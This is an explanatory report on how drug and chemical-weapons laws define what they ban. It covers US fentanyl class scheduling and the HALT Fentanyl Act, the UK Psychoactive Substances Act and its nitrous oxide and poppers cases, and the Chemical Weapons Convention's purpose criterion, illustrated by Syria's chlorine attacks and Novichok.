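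For years Congress extended the deadline instead. In February 2020 it moved the expiry date to May 2021, and more short extensions followed. When a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) discussed a permanent ban in December 2021, the deadline was the end of January, and the latest proposal was to move it to 18 February. Later expiry dates included 31 December 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues*, 2024), 31 March 2025 and 30 September 2025.

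The ban became permanent on 16 July 2025, when President Trump signed the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), known as the HALT Fentanyl Act. The act copies the DEA's five-part definition almost word for word. The Attorney General may publish a list of substances that fit, but a substance's absence from the list "does not negate the control status". The DEA still lists substances by name, and in September 2025 its *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2025) placed seven more members of the family on schedule I individually.

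### Whether new variants declined

Forensic laboratories report the drugs that police send them. Their reports of fentanyl variants not scheduled by name fell by 89 per cent, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019, mostly because some variants had moved to another category. Shortly before its order, the DEA had listed eleven variants by name, and GAO left those out of the second figure. Laboratories reported the eleven 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Including them brings the total for those years to 5,852, a fall of about 17 per cent.

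The count of new variants is better evidence, because relabelling cannot explain it. The DEA identified 26 between January 2016 and January 2018, and only 12 in the two and a half years after the order. The later ones were also much rarer. Acryl fentanyl, one of the earlier group, appeared in 2,149 reports over two years, more than four times the total for all 12 later variants. Manufacturers probably lost interest in inventing variants.

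It is harder to establish whether they did so because of the American ban, and GAO did not try to determine the cause. China, then a major source of these drugs, put its own class control into force on 1 May 2019. American officials described it as slightly broader than theirs, since it also covered some precursors (ingredients for making the drugs). DEA officials believed that the American ban mattered most but that China's control and the individual listings had helped. Prices, the availability of other drugs and police priorities could also have had an effect. Fentanyl itself was becoming more common, and traffickers with a cheap supply of it have less reason to pay a chemist for a variant.

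Border seizures show how quickly the trade adapted. Customs officers intercepted fentanyl or its variants arriving from China 352 times in fiscal year 2018 and 10 times in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669, as criminal groups imported precursors and made the drug there. The decline from China began well before China's law took effect, perhaps because manufacturers expected the law or because American inspections had improved. These records do not separate fentanyl from its variants, so they are better evidence of changing routes than of whether either definition worked.

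GAO's figures stop in 2020, but more recent sentencing data show that variants have not disappeared. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*, federal courts sentenced 126 people for trafficking in them in fiscal year 2019 and 348 in fiscal year 2024. Most such cases seem to involve variants that the DEA had already listed by name. The invention of new variants may therefore have slowed, but class control did not end the trade.

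### The move to nitazenes

A family definition does not cover drugs from another family. Nitazenes are synthetic opioids with a different core structure from fentanyl's, so the five changes do not cover them, however potent they are. The DEA's 2025 threat assessment, quoted in the drug-policy magazine Filter's *DEA Annual Report*, reports that new nitazenes appear "when the ones currently on the market become riskier to produce" because of regulation and scheduling. Fentanyl variants went through the same cycle before 2018. The DEA's remark is about one nitazene replacing another, so it is weaker evidence that the fentanyl bans drove manufacturers to nitazenes in the first place, although that would have been a natural response.

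Britain and China responded by controlling nitazenes as a family, Britain in January 2025 and China in July 2025. These controls cover variants of one more core structure, but chemists can still look for a different one.

The DEA's assessment also describes a workaround further up the supply chain, where suppliers offer "designer" fentanyl precursors that arguably fall outside the regulations. A broader rule could cover some of these products. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) mentions a 2019 bill that would have banned opioids based on the receptor they act on, regardless of structure. That would have been close to the approach of Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act, which bans substances by their effect.

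### Thousands of untested substances

The definition may also cover too much. It puts thousands of substances on the strictest schedule, and nobody knows what most of them do. The health department had evaluated fifteen by March 2021 and found that every one was an active opioid with high abuse potential. Those fifteen are weak evidence about the rest, because the DEA had asked about substances found in police seizures, and dealers do not knowingly stock drugs that have no effect. Of 31 variants that the DEA had listed by name and that would otherwise fit the definition, five have accepted medical uses. One of them, remifentanil, relieves pain during surgery. If nobody had discovered this use before 2018, the order would have put remifentanil on schedule I.

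Small changes to an opioid can reverse its effect. Naloxone, the standard treatment for an opioid overdose, resembles heroin in structure. It is not in the fentanyl family, but researchers told GAO that the family might contain an undiscovered antidote. They also said that placing a substance in schedule I makes it difficult to do the research needed to remove it.

The DEA replied that it had approved all 28 researchers who applied to work on the family in the first two years. The median wait for a complete application was 56 days, and the longest was 216. But state and university approvals come first, and the whole process can take more than a year. The approval rate also leaves out people who never applied. One researcher at a small institution said he had no schedule I registration because he could not manage the paperwork without support.

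Congress tried to meet this objection in the HALT Fentanyl Act by changing the rules for research on all schedule I drugs. Scientists already registered to work with schedule I or II drugs can start 30 days after notifying the government if certain federal departments fund or conduct the work, or if it falls under an exemption for testing new medicines. The government must answer applications from scientists without a registration within 45 days. Colleagues can share a registration, and a team already studying a substance when it is added to schedule I can continue while applying for permission. Privately funded chemists who have not yet applied to test a medicine do not get the faster procedure.

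The Act does not include a quick way to remove a harmless substance from the schedule. A group of federal agencies recommended one in 2019. It would have halved the number of scientific factors to consider and given the DEA 90 days to act on a finding that a substance had no abuse potential. Several rival bills contained a similar provision. Without such a provision, a substance that turns out to be inert stays on schedule I until the DEA completes the ordinary procedure or Congress intervenes.

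### *United States v. McCray* and the meaning of "analogue"

Mandatory minimum sentences make such mistakes more serious. A person who deals 40 grams of a mixture containing fentanyl faces at least five years in prison. For a mixture containing "any analogue" of fentanyl, the threshold is 10 grams, and 100 grams brings at least ten years. These weights include the whole mixture, so a trace of the analogue is enough, even if it is weaker than fentanyl. In a letter published by Human Rights Watch as *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021), civil rights groups warned that class control would worsen mass incarceration and racial disparities.

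Torri McCray's case depended on what "analogue" means in that sentencing rule. In the summer of 2017, he sold butyryl fentanyl to a government informant in western New York. The DEA had temporarily listed that drug by name the year before. McCray pointed out that the Analogue Act's definition of a "controlled substance analogue" excludes any substance already on a schedule. He argued that a listed drug therefore could not be an analogue of fentanyl, and that the five-year minimum did not apply.

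A magistrate judge agreed with McCray, but in 2018 the district judge, Lawrence Vilardo, did not. He noted that the sentencing rule uses the word "analogue" rather than the defined phrase, so the word's ordinary meaning applies. McCray's reading would also have given dealers in unlisted variants harsher sentences than dealers in variants that the government had specifically found dangerous. The Second Circuit affirmed. In *United States v. McCray*, Nardini (2021) took the ordinary meaning from a dictionary, which defines an analogue as a compound "structurally similar to another". He rejected the argument that the rule gave no fair warning, because McCray had admitted when pleading guilty that butyryl fentanyl was an analogue of fentanyl. The Seventh Circuit reads the rule the same way.

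The textual argument is strong, but it awkwardly leaves one statute with two meanings of "analogue". The looser meaning, which triggers a mandatory sentence, does not require a similar effect or specify how similar the structures must be.

The dispute mattered for class control because the 2018 order had made every member of the family a listed drug. If McCray had been right, none of them would have counted as an analogue for sentencing. Congressional Research Service's *United States v. McCray and Criminal Sentences for Fentanyl Analogue Offenses* (2025) describes the competing proposals, including a bill that would have exempted the family from these minimums and let courts resentence people if a substance later came off the schedule. Congress took the harsher course in the HALT Fentanyl Act, adding "or a fentanyl-related substance" to the sentencing rule and declaring its agreement with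 Vilardo's decision.

That declaration still matters in practice. Under the Act, a substance that the DEA lists by name no longer counts as a fentanyl-related substance. The DEA listed seven drugs by name in September 2025, so mandatory minimums for them again appear to depend on whether each is an "analogue" in the dictionary sense.

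## The UK Psychoactive Substances Act: banning by effect

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since 26 May 2016, bans substances for their effects on people, regardless of chemical structure. Chemists therefore cannot escape it by starting from a different core molecule, as they can with a definition based on a chemical family. Until then, British drug law had relied on the schedules of the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. The 2016 Act makes it an offence to supply any substance that can alter a person's mental state if it is supplied for that purpose and is not exempt.

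The Act targeted the trade in "legal highs", many of them synthetic drugs that imitated cannabis or stimulants. *An Evaluation of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (Burgess, 2021) cites an estimate that over 250 British shops and 100 to 150 websites sold them in 2013. Sellers got round medicines and trading standards laws with labels such as "plant food" and "not for human consumption", much as McFadden did in Virginia.

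### What the Act covers

The UK Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* defines a psychoactive substance as anything "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it", unless it is exempt. A substance produces such an effect if it alters the person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Breathing in fumes counts as consuming. The definition sets no dose or minimum strength of effect and does not mention harm.

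Without exemptions, the Act would cover beer and tea. Schedule 1 exempts alcohol, nicotine and tobacco products, caffeine, food and medicinal products, along with drugs already controlled under the 1971 Act. Schedule 2 exempts certain activities in healthcare and research. Ministers can add or vary exemptions if both Houses of Parliament approve, but can remove only exemptions that ministers added.

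The Act still depends on a list, but the list is of permitted substances, so omissions widen the ban instead of narrowing it. The ban covers a dangerous new drug even if officials overlook it, but it may also cover a harmless product they forgot to exempt. Barrister Blogger's *The Psychoactive Substances Act is a bad law* (2016) pointed out that the definition probably includes air freshener, flowers and incense, though it accepted that nobody would prosecute a florist.

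The wording of the offences protects florists. A supplier is guilty only if they know, or are reckless about whether, somebody is likely to consume the substance "for its psychoactive effects". They must also know or suspect, or "ought to know or suspect", that the substance is psychoactive. A careless supplier can meet that last standard, whereas *McFadden* requires actual knowledge. For possession with intent to supply, the accused must actually have known or suspected that the substance was psychoactive. Possession for personal use is legal, except in prisons and other places of detention. The Act combines an effect test with a purpose test, and it is mostly the purpose test that protects ordinary shops.

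### How to prove an effect

In a July 2015 letter, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD, 2015), the expert body that advises ministers on drug law, supported a ban on "novel" psychoactive substances but objected that ministers had left that word out of the bill. It thought a complete list of desirable exemptions would be almost impossible to write, and gave the example of herbal remedies that help people. It also warned that psychoactivity "cannot be unequivocally proven", because the only definitive evidence is human experience, which usually nobody has documented. A second letter repeated that the evidence often might not stand up in court. When MPs asked the council's chair, Les Iversen, about this, he called it "the critical point", according to the UK Parliament transcript.

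The council had recommended scientific rather than everyday terms, but ministers kept the broad definition. Burgess reports that the government rejected the recommendation as contrary to its intentions. It used laboratory work to deal with the problem of proof. According to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), a forensic laboratory first matches the seized substance to a reference sample. If scientists have already tested that compound in vitro (in laboratory vessels, not in people), the government supplies a statement of the results and an expert witness. If nobody has tested it, the police must decide whether to pursue a prosecution once somebody has commissioned the tests.

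In practice, scientists can establish the effect once for each compound, and in later cases laboratories mainly have to identify the powder, as they would under a schedule. A new compound is illegal from the start, but proving this takes longer. Defendants in several cases involving synthetic cannabinoids argued that the tests did not show an effect in humans, but Crown Court judges found that the substances fell within the Act.

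### Laughing gas in the courts

Defence lawyers had better arguments with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which doctors and dentists have long used as an anaesthetic. Caterers use it to whip cream, and *Nitrous oxide*, an official assessment of the gas's harms, also mentions its use in vehicle fuel. Dealers bought the small canisters made for whipping cream and sold the gas in balloons, often at music festivals.

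In August 2017, nitrous oxide prosecutions failed at Southwark and Taunton because the Act exempts medicinal products. Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office will continue to pursue hippy crack cases* reports that the Southwark case collapsed because of the "firm" view of the Crown's own expert, the Oxford professor Philip Cowen. The Home Office replied that supplying the gas for its psychoactive effect was still illegal, and that courts would have to decide case by case whether the exemption applied. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government says nitrous oxide is still illegal despite prosecution failures* (2017) reports that the Home Office had no plans to tighten the Act.

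This made it hard for the public to know what the law covered. Burgess describes the case of Daniel Halpin, who was caught at a festival the following month with 1,707 canisters. He honestly believed, from news coverage of the failed trials, that the Act did not cover the gas. Ignorance of the law was no defence, and he received a suspended prison sentence.

The Court of Appeal considered the exemption for medicines that autumn in *R v Chapman & Ors* (2017). Four people convicted of possessing the gas with intent to supply argued that it was a medicine regardless of its intended use. But the Act takes its definition of "medicinal product" from regulations that implemented a European directive, and the EU's highest court had already interpreted that directive in a German case about synthetic cannabinoids. It held that a medicine had to benefit health and that authorities had to consider each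 product's circumstances, including how people used it.

The British judges concluded that one product could be exempt and another banned even if they had exactly the same chemical composition. Nitrous oxide supplied to a hospital is a medicine. The gas in these cases was not, because its makers had packed it for catering and the dealers meant to sell it for recreational use. This reading brings purpose back into the law through an exemption, and prosecutors must prove what the accused intended. Sonny Chapman had 13,800 canisters in a storage unit and another 408 in his car, and said that nearly all of them were for whipping cream in his catering business. The prosecution had to disprove this. He also had bags of balloons in the car, which probably weakened his account.

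On the eve of the hearing, the defence also produced a paper by David Nutt, a neuropsychopharmacologist at Imperial College London. Nutt argued that nobody had proved that nitrous oxide was psychoactive in the Act's sense, and that only a brain-imaging study of volunteers could do so. His argument was close to the ACMD's 2015 warning, but concerned a gas that people had inhaled for pleasure for over two centuries. The judges refused to admit the paper. They wrote that such a study might satisfy "scientific purity" but was "not a legal necessity", and noted that Nutt had not explained how the gas anaesthetises people. Their reasoning seems right for nitrous oxide, whose effects are familiar, but is less reassuring for a compound that hardly anyone has taken.

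Nutt had also suggested that the gas might affect the brain indirectly, by relaxing blood vessels. The difference between direct and indirect effects mattered because of poppers, inhaled liquids (alkyl nitrites) used recreationally since the 1960s. While the bill was going through Parliament, the government believed it covered poppers. In March 2016 the ACMD advised that the Act covered only substances acting directly on the central nervous system, and the responsible minister, Bradley (2016), agreed.

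In *R v Rochester* (2018), a man convicted over 165 canisters of nitrous oxide at a London festival relied on that advice. Burgess recounts that the Court of Appeal rejected his argument. The Act does not distinguish direct from indirect effects, so an indirect effect was enough, and judges could not use the council's view or the minister's acceptance of it to interpret the statute. The judges also would not resolve the doubt in the defendant's favour. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, so Rochester could not bring the kind of constitutional challenge available in the United States.

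The ruling meant that sellers of poppers could no longer rely on the minister's assurance. In 2020 the government asked the ACMD whether to exempt poppers, and in May 2024 the council recommended an exemption in *Alkyl nitrites (“poppers”)*. *Poppers, the Politics of Exemption and the Characteristics of Poppers Users* (Measham, McCormack and colleagues, 2025) explains that the council did so because gay and bisexual men use poppers to reduce the risk of injury during sex. Shops, meanwhile, sold poppers as room deodoriser or leather cleaner. *Alkyl nitrites* says the warning "not for inhalation" confuses users and may lead some to swallow the liquid, which is much more dangerous than inhaling it.

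### What changed after the ban

The Act required ministers to review its operation after 30 months. The Home Office expected that shops would stop selling the drugs, which would make them harder to get and so reduce use and harm. It checked for these results by comparing conditions before and after May 2016. Because the ban applied to the whole country at once, researchers had no unaffected region for comparison.

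Open sales of the drugs largely ended. Six months after the ban began, police had identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling them and 31 head shops (shops selling drug paraphernalia) that had closed, and had made 492 arrests. Police hardly used the Act's milder powers, such as warning notices. Of the 28 forces in England and Wales that answered a question about these notices, 25 had issued none and the other three had issued nine in total.

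Earlier enforcement deserves some of the credit for ending shop sales. Police and council officers in Northern Ireland had used consumer protection rules to end them before the Act took effect, and a Scottish operation in October 2015 had nearly ended them there. One officer said that 14 of the 24 shops in his area closed in the final week before the ban, before police could deliver a warning letter. Those closures look more like an effect of the Act, since a shopkeeper who knows that every substitute will be illegal has little reason to stay open.

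Street dealers then became the main source, especially for synthetic cannabinoids. Prices rose and supply fell, though the evidence for this came mostly from interviews and similar research. In the national crime survey, however, recreational users still named shops and the internet as important sources.

Use of new psychoactive substances fell considerably among adults after the Act, mainly among those aged 16 to 24. The Home Office thought the Act probably caused much of this fall, since overall drug use had not fallen and people seemed no less willing to admit to using these substances. It also found no significant change among children under 16, no apparent change in nitrous oxide use, and continued or increased use of new psychoactive substances in prisons. Deaths involving these substances fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland, where the same Act applied, so the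 Act alone cannot explain the difference.

The set of substances under review also changed. In December 2016, seven months after the ban began, ministers moved a large group of synthetic cannabinoids onto the schedules of the 1971 Act. Later changes in the use of those drugs could therefore be due to either law. The researchers could not tell how many users had switched to other drugs, because no survey followed the same people over time.

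New substances continued to appear, although the laboratory samples were few. The Home Office suggested that manufacturers supply a world market and may be avoiding other countries' schedules. It also suggested that they may still want to avoid the 1971 Act, which has heavier penalties and usually bans possession too. If so, the effect test ended the lawful trade but left a reason to design around the 1971 Act's list, since a dealer with an unlisted drug still risks a lighter sentence than one with a listed drug.

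In its review, the Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform, which campaigns for drug law reform, interpreted the same review as an admission of failure in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), and Burgess argues that the Act failed. The review's findings are more mixed than any of these conclusions. Open sales had largely stopped, but new drugs kept appearing, and changes in use and harm varied by population group and place.

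Banning every substance by the same test also gives judges little guidance on sentencing. The Act's maximum penalty for supply is seven years whatever the substance, whereas the 1971 Act sorts drugs into three classes by harm. Burgess found that one festival dealer received 42 months over hundreds of canisters of nitrous oxide in July 2016, while Rochester received two months for an offence a week later. Another man, with nearly 48,000 canisters, got a suspended sentence. Differences in criminal records and guilty pleas may explain part of the range.

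Ministers put nitrous oxide into the lowest of those classes, Class C, in November 2023, which made possessing it for recreation an offence. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) has since reported a four-month sentence for possessing it with intent to supply. The effect test had covered the gas for seven years before ministers listed it, much as the Analogue Act covered XLR-11 for a few months before that drug was listed.

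### Ireland's ban and New Zealand's approval route

Britain based its law on Ireland's Criminal Justice (Psychoactive Substances) Act 2010, although Burgess notes that nobody had formally evaluated the Irish law. The Irish definition is narrower. It covers only substances that can cause dependence, or that can affect the nervous system enough to produce hallucinations or a "significant" change in such things as thinking, behaviour or mood. The word "significant" helps to exclude mild substances, but prosecutors have to prove that the change is large enough. Barrister Blogger expected enforcement to be no easier in Britain than it had been in Ireland. The roughly 270 British prosecutions counted in the 2018 review suggest that this was too pessimistic, though the Home Office could not say whether convictions were easy to obtain.

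New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act 2013 also presumed that a new recreational drug was illegal, but a manufacturer could apply to sell one by showing that it posed no more than a low risk of harm to users. The manufacturer had to produce the evidence, so the state did not need to investigate every new molecule. Some products already on sale received interim approval while officials prepared the full system.

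Those interim products were the only ones ever sold lawfully under the scheme. After public complaints about the shops and their customers, Parliament amended the Act in May 2014 to cancel all the interim approvals. The amendment also stopped the regulator from considering animal tests as evidence that a product was safe, but still allowed some as evidence that it was dangerous. Researchers normally need animal safety data before they can give a new compound to human volunteers, so applicants could not easily obtain human evidence either. The Act also gave no figure for "low risk" that a company could aim for before paying for trials.

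Since May 2014, New Zealand's law has in practice been a blanket ban. No product has completed the full approval process, because legislators kept the safety standard but ruled out the usual means of meeting it. The definition of a psychoactive substance was not the obstacle. Any ban with an approval route runs the same risk, including the charter system proposed for American AI firms.

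## The Chemical Weapons Convention: banning by purpose

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a toxic chemical counts as a banned weapon depends on what its holder intends to do with it. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act also has a purpose test, but mainly to stop its very broad effect test from covering florists and other ordinary suppliers. The Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997, and 193 states have joined it. Member states may not develop, make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons, and those that had stockpiles had to destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that they comply.

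### The definition in Article II

The ban depends on three paragraphs of Article II, which the OPCW publishes in full.

- Paragraph 1(a) makes all toxic chemicals and their precursors (here, the ingredients for making them) chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This is the general purpose criterion.
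- Paragraph 2 defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill people or animals, incapacitate them for a time or harm them permanently through its "chemical action on life processes". It does not matter where the chemical came from or how somebody made it.
- Paragraph 9 sets out the permitted purposes. They are peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not rely on poisoning people; and law enforcement, "including domestic riot control".

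Paragraph 2 defines toxic chemicals by their effects. Like the British definition of a psychoactive substance, it sets no dose, so bleach and common painkillers also count. It excludes chemicals that harm only plants and those that injure people only by burning or exploding.

The permitted purposes then exempt nearly all of these chemicals from the ban, but only if the holder has such a purpose and the type and quantity of the chemical fit it. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a commentary on the treaty, gives the example of police, who could not use nerve gas to capture escaping prisoners even though law enforcement is a permitted purpose. An army, however, may keep toxic chemicals as fuels, lubricants or cleaners.

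The rest of paragraph 1 covers munitions and equipment "specifically designed" for poisoning people. These count as chemical weapons on their own, so the definition includes an empty shell built for poison gas but not an ordinary artillery piece that could fire it. According to the same commentary, the drafters wanted the definition to cover all "known and unknown, and future toxic chemicals".

### The same chlorine in five situations

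Chlorine shows how the definition works. Waterworks use it to kill microbes, but it can also kill people who breathe it, and the German army used it as a weapon in April 1915. Suppose a town's waterworks uses one tonne a month.

| Situation | Is the chlorine a chemical weapon? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The works keeps three tonnes to disinfect drinking water | No | The purpose is peaceful, chlorine is a normal disinfectant, and three months' supply is a normal stock |
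| An officer orders the manager to set aside one tonne for an attack | Yes, that tonne is, even before anybody moves it | The order, which changes the intended purpose |
| The works keeps 300 tonnes and nobody can explain why | Probably | The quantity does not fit the stated purpose, even if no order turns up |
| Soldiers load the tonne into munitions for use against people | Yes | The purpose. The munitions are also weapons in their own right if somebody specifically designed them to release poison |
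| The army takes a tonne to disinfect water at a base | No | The purpose is military but does not involve poisoning anyone |

A chemist who tested the chlorine would get the same result in all five cases. Investigators would need other evidence, such as the officer's order, the delivery records or the munition itself. The quantity condition helps them because they can measure a stock without knowing anyone's intent.

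The state where the waterworks is located must look for this evidence first, because the Convention obliges it to ensure that people on its territory use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. Its officials might compare the deliveries with the amount of water treated. Other governments that suspect a breach can demand an explanation or ask the OPCW to inspect. The Convention has no express rule on who bears the burden of proof. Because permitted use is an exception to the ban, a state with an unusual stock of toxic chemicals would be expected to explain it, but a court trying the manager for a crime would normally expect the prosecution to prove the forbidden purpose.

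### How negotiators arrived at purpose

Diplomats had tried other ways of defining what to ban. In 1922 a subcommittee of the Washington naval conference reported that the kinds of gas and their effects on people "cannot be taken as a basis for limitation". According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of these early efforts, the subcommittee reasoned that industry already used several war gases in peacetime and that nobody could prevent research that might discover new ones.

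Three years later, at a conference on the arms trade, the American delegate Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting poison gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". His proposal already defined the banned gases by their purpose. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), Burton recognised that somebody would have to distinguish gases for war from gases for industry, and suggested that military experts do it.

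The experts could not find one. Scientists told them that industry used all the necessary materials every day, and one professor warned that a country could convert its chemical factories "almost overnight", according to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015). Delegates also objected that an export ban would leave countries that had no chemical industry defenceless against those that did. The conference gave up on the ban and instead produced the Geneva Protocol of June 1925, which prohibits the use of gas in war but lets states make and keep it.

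A ban on possessing chemical weapons needed a definition that would work in peacetime, when a factory capable of making them might be making dyes. The Trench (2015) traces the foundations of the general purpose criterion to a May 1932 report by a League of Nations commission. Negotiators then put the full criterion into a draft disarmament treaty, but the conference considering it ended in 1934 without agreement.

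States first adopted the criterion in the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Britain tabled a draft ban on biological weapons alone in July 1969 (Hansard, 1969), and the Convention came into force in 1975. Western governments said they could accept it without strict inspections because biological weapons had little military value. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide produced by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, during the later negotiations on chemical weapons, is somewhat sceptical of that explanation. It points out that armed forces thought chemical weapons useful and were reluctant to give them up.

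The biological treaty has neither a list of agents nor an inspectorate. *Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson*, evidence to a British parliamentary committee from about 2000, reports that persuasive signs of Soviet cheating were accumulating by the mid-1980s. The criterion clearly covered such a weapons programme, but other states had no right to inspect.

Negotiators seriously considered a list of banned chemicals. In 1974 Japan proposed to ban identified chemicals and let states exempt others until inspectors could check them. Under one version, each state could suspend the treaty for certain chemicals, and the exemptions would shrink over time. Under the other, the treaty would list only the chemicals that no state could exempt, and the list would grow. The Soviet bloc's 1972 draft had proposed a comprehensive ban but no international inspections, except as a last resort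 through the UN Security Council. Britain's 1976 draft included on-site inspections but did not clearly define a chemical weapon.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the late 1970s that the ban should be comprehensive, which seemed to end the idea of starting with a partial ban. They disagreed about inspections for another decade. By August 1992, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) contained the final wording of Article II.

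Perry Robinson gives two reasons for banning by purpose. Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, so a treaty could not ban the chemicals themselves. A list would also have covered only the weapons known when the treaty was written. He writes that the result is "not in fact a prohibition of chemical weapons at all" but a prohibition of certain purposes.

### What the schedules are for

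The Convention has three schedules of named chemicals and chemical families. These schedules determine what governments must report and where inspectors go, but the ban is not limited to the chemicals they list.

- Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
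- Schedule 2 contains toxic chemicals and precursors that industry uses in modest amounts.
- Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of some plastics.

Factories that handle these chemicals above certain quantities must report to their government, which passes the information to the OPCW. States may transfer Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals only to other members of the Convention, and can sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member only if it certifies the end use and promises not to pass them on. Many exporting countries also impose catch-all controls on unlisted chemicals.

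A drug that no schedule names is therefore legal unless another rule covers it, whereas a poison intended for use as a weapon is illegal even if it is unlisted. Pearson (2002), a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory, writes in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, a report on a NATO workshop, that the chemical weapons schedules were "never intended to be, and never could be, comprehensive".

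Negotiators also combined purpose with a quantity threshold. A factory counts as a chemical weapons production facility if it made a Schedule 1 chemical, or any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in that country. The second criterion covers factories for unlisted agents, and the threshold makes it easier to apply than a test of intention alone. A small exemption protects laboratories and plants that produce such a chemical only as an unavoidable by-product.

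In practice, officials may treat the schedules as the whole ban. The American commentary predicted that "most States Parties will likely focus on the Schedules". Participants in Pearson's workshop heard that the Convention's scope had tended to narrow in its first five years. Perry Robinson noticed that a British government report for 1998 on the Convention did not mention the general purpose criterion.

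### What inspectors cannot see

OPCW inspectors have little routine access to unlisted chemicals. On an ordinary visit they check whether a factory's declaration is complete and accurate, and according to the OPCW they "do not adopt an investigative approach". Perry Robinson counted 29 chemicals and 14 families on the schedules when he wrote, and warned that the inspectorate might be blind to everything else.

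As a partial exception, plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals must also declare themselves, and inspectors visit some of them. But these visits are meant in particular to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, so inspectors might have no reason to test for a new, unlisted poison. They also have only 24 hours, and Pearson's workshop questioned whether that was long enough. Even this rule does not cover chlorine plants, because chlorine contains no carbon.

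If one state suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not, and the other state may not refuse. Inspectors could then look for an unlisted chemical. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. Governments may fear that an inspection that finds nothing would clear a guilty state. Pearson also reported that practice inspections had revealed serious logistical problems.

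National authorities, the government offices each member must set up, are therefore responsible for most toxic chemicals. They know local industry better than an inspector from The Hague. But a state running a secret programme is unlikely to report itself, and an honest state may lack the staff or laws to do the job. In 2002 many members had still not told the OPCW what laws they had passed. Perry Robinson thought that Britain was making a serious effort to apply the criterion to unlisted chemicals and that no other country matched it.

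### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. It did not have to declare chlorine held for industrial use.

Chlorine attacks began within months. In 2014 an OPCW fact-finding mission concluded with high confidence that chlorine had been used as a weapon "systematically and repeatedly" in three villages in northern Syria. No schedule lists chlorine, but the attacks were still illegal because releasing it over a village is not a permitted purpose on any reading of paragraph 9. The Syrian government responded by denying that it had done so.

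The dispute was mainly about who had carried out the attacks, and the mission had no power to decide that. A joint UN-OPCW investigation took on the question in 2015 and held Syrian government forces responsible for several chlorine attacks. Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In 2018 the Convention's members voted to let the OPCW identify attackers itself.

In January 2023, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people whom the report identified by name. The investigators examined and rejected Syria and Russia's claim that opposition groups had staged the scene. Because the cylinders were of an ordinary industrial type, the finding depended on where they had landed, how they had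 got there and what had happened to the people in the buildings.

That finding about a single attack took nearly five years. The members had already imposed the main penalty in April 2021, when they suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation.

The investigation of Syria's older weapons has continued since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Inspectors had therefore missed part of the arsenal despite examining Syria for more than a decade. This was not a failure of the criterion, because Syria had a clear duty to declare the bombs and evaded it by concealing them.

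### Novichok, before and after listing

Soviet scientists secretly developed the nerve agents called Novichok late in the Cold War. A Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in 1992, but negotiators left the agents off the schedules they were completing that year. Pearson's 2002 report rejected some observers' view that this had left a gap in the Convention, because the definition already covered every toxic chemical intended as a weapon.

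In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after spraying herself with the agent from a discarded perfume bottle. The British government identified the agent as a Novichok, and OPCW laboratories confirmed this. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. No schedule listed the substance at the time, but the poisoning was still clearly a use of a chemical weapon under Article II.

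In November 2019 the members added several families of these agents and one further chemical to Schedule 1, partly on a Russian proposal. This was the first time they had extended the schedules, and the new entries took effect in June 2020. The agents were already illegal as weapons, but listing them brought them under the one-tonne limit, the reporting duties and the trade restrictions. Those controls had not covered them for 27 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure, in part because governments were reluctant to publicise the chemical structures.

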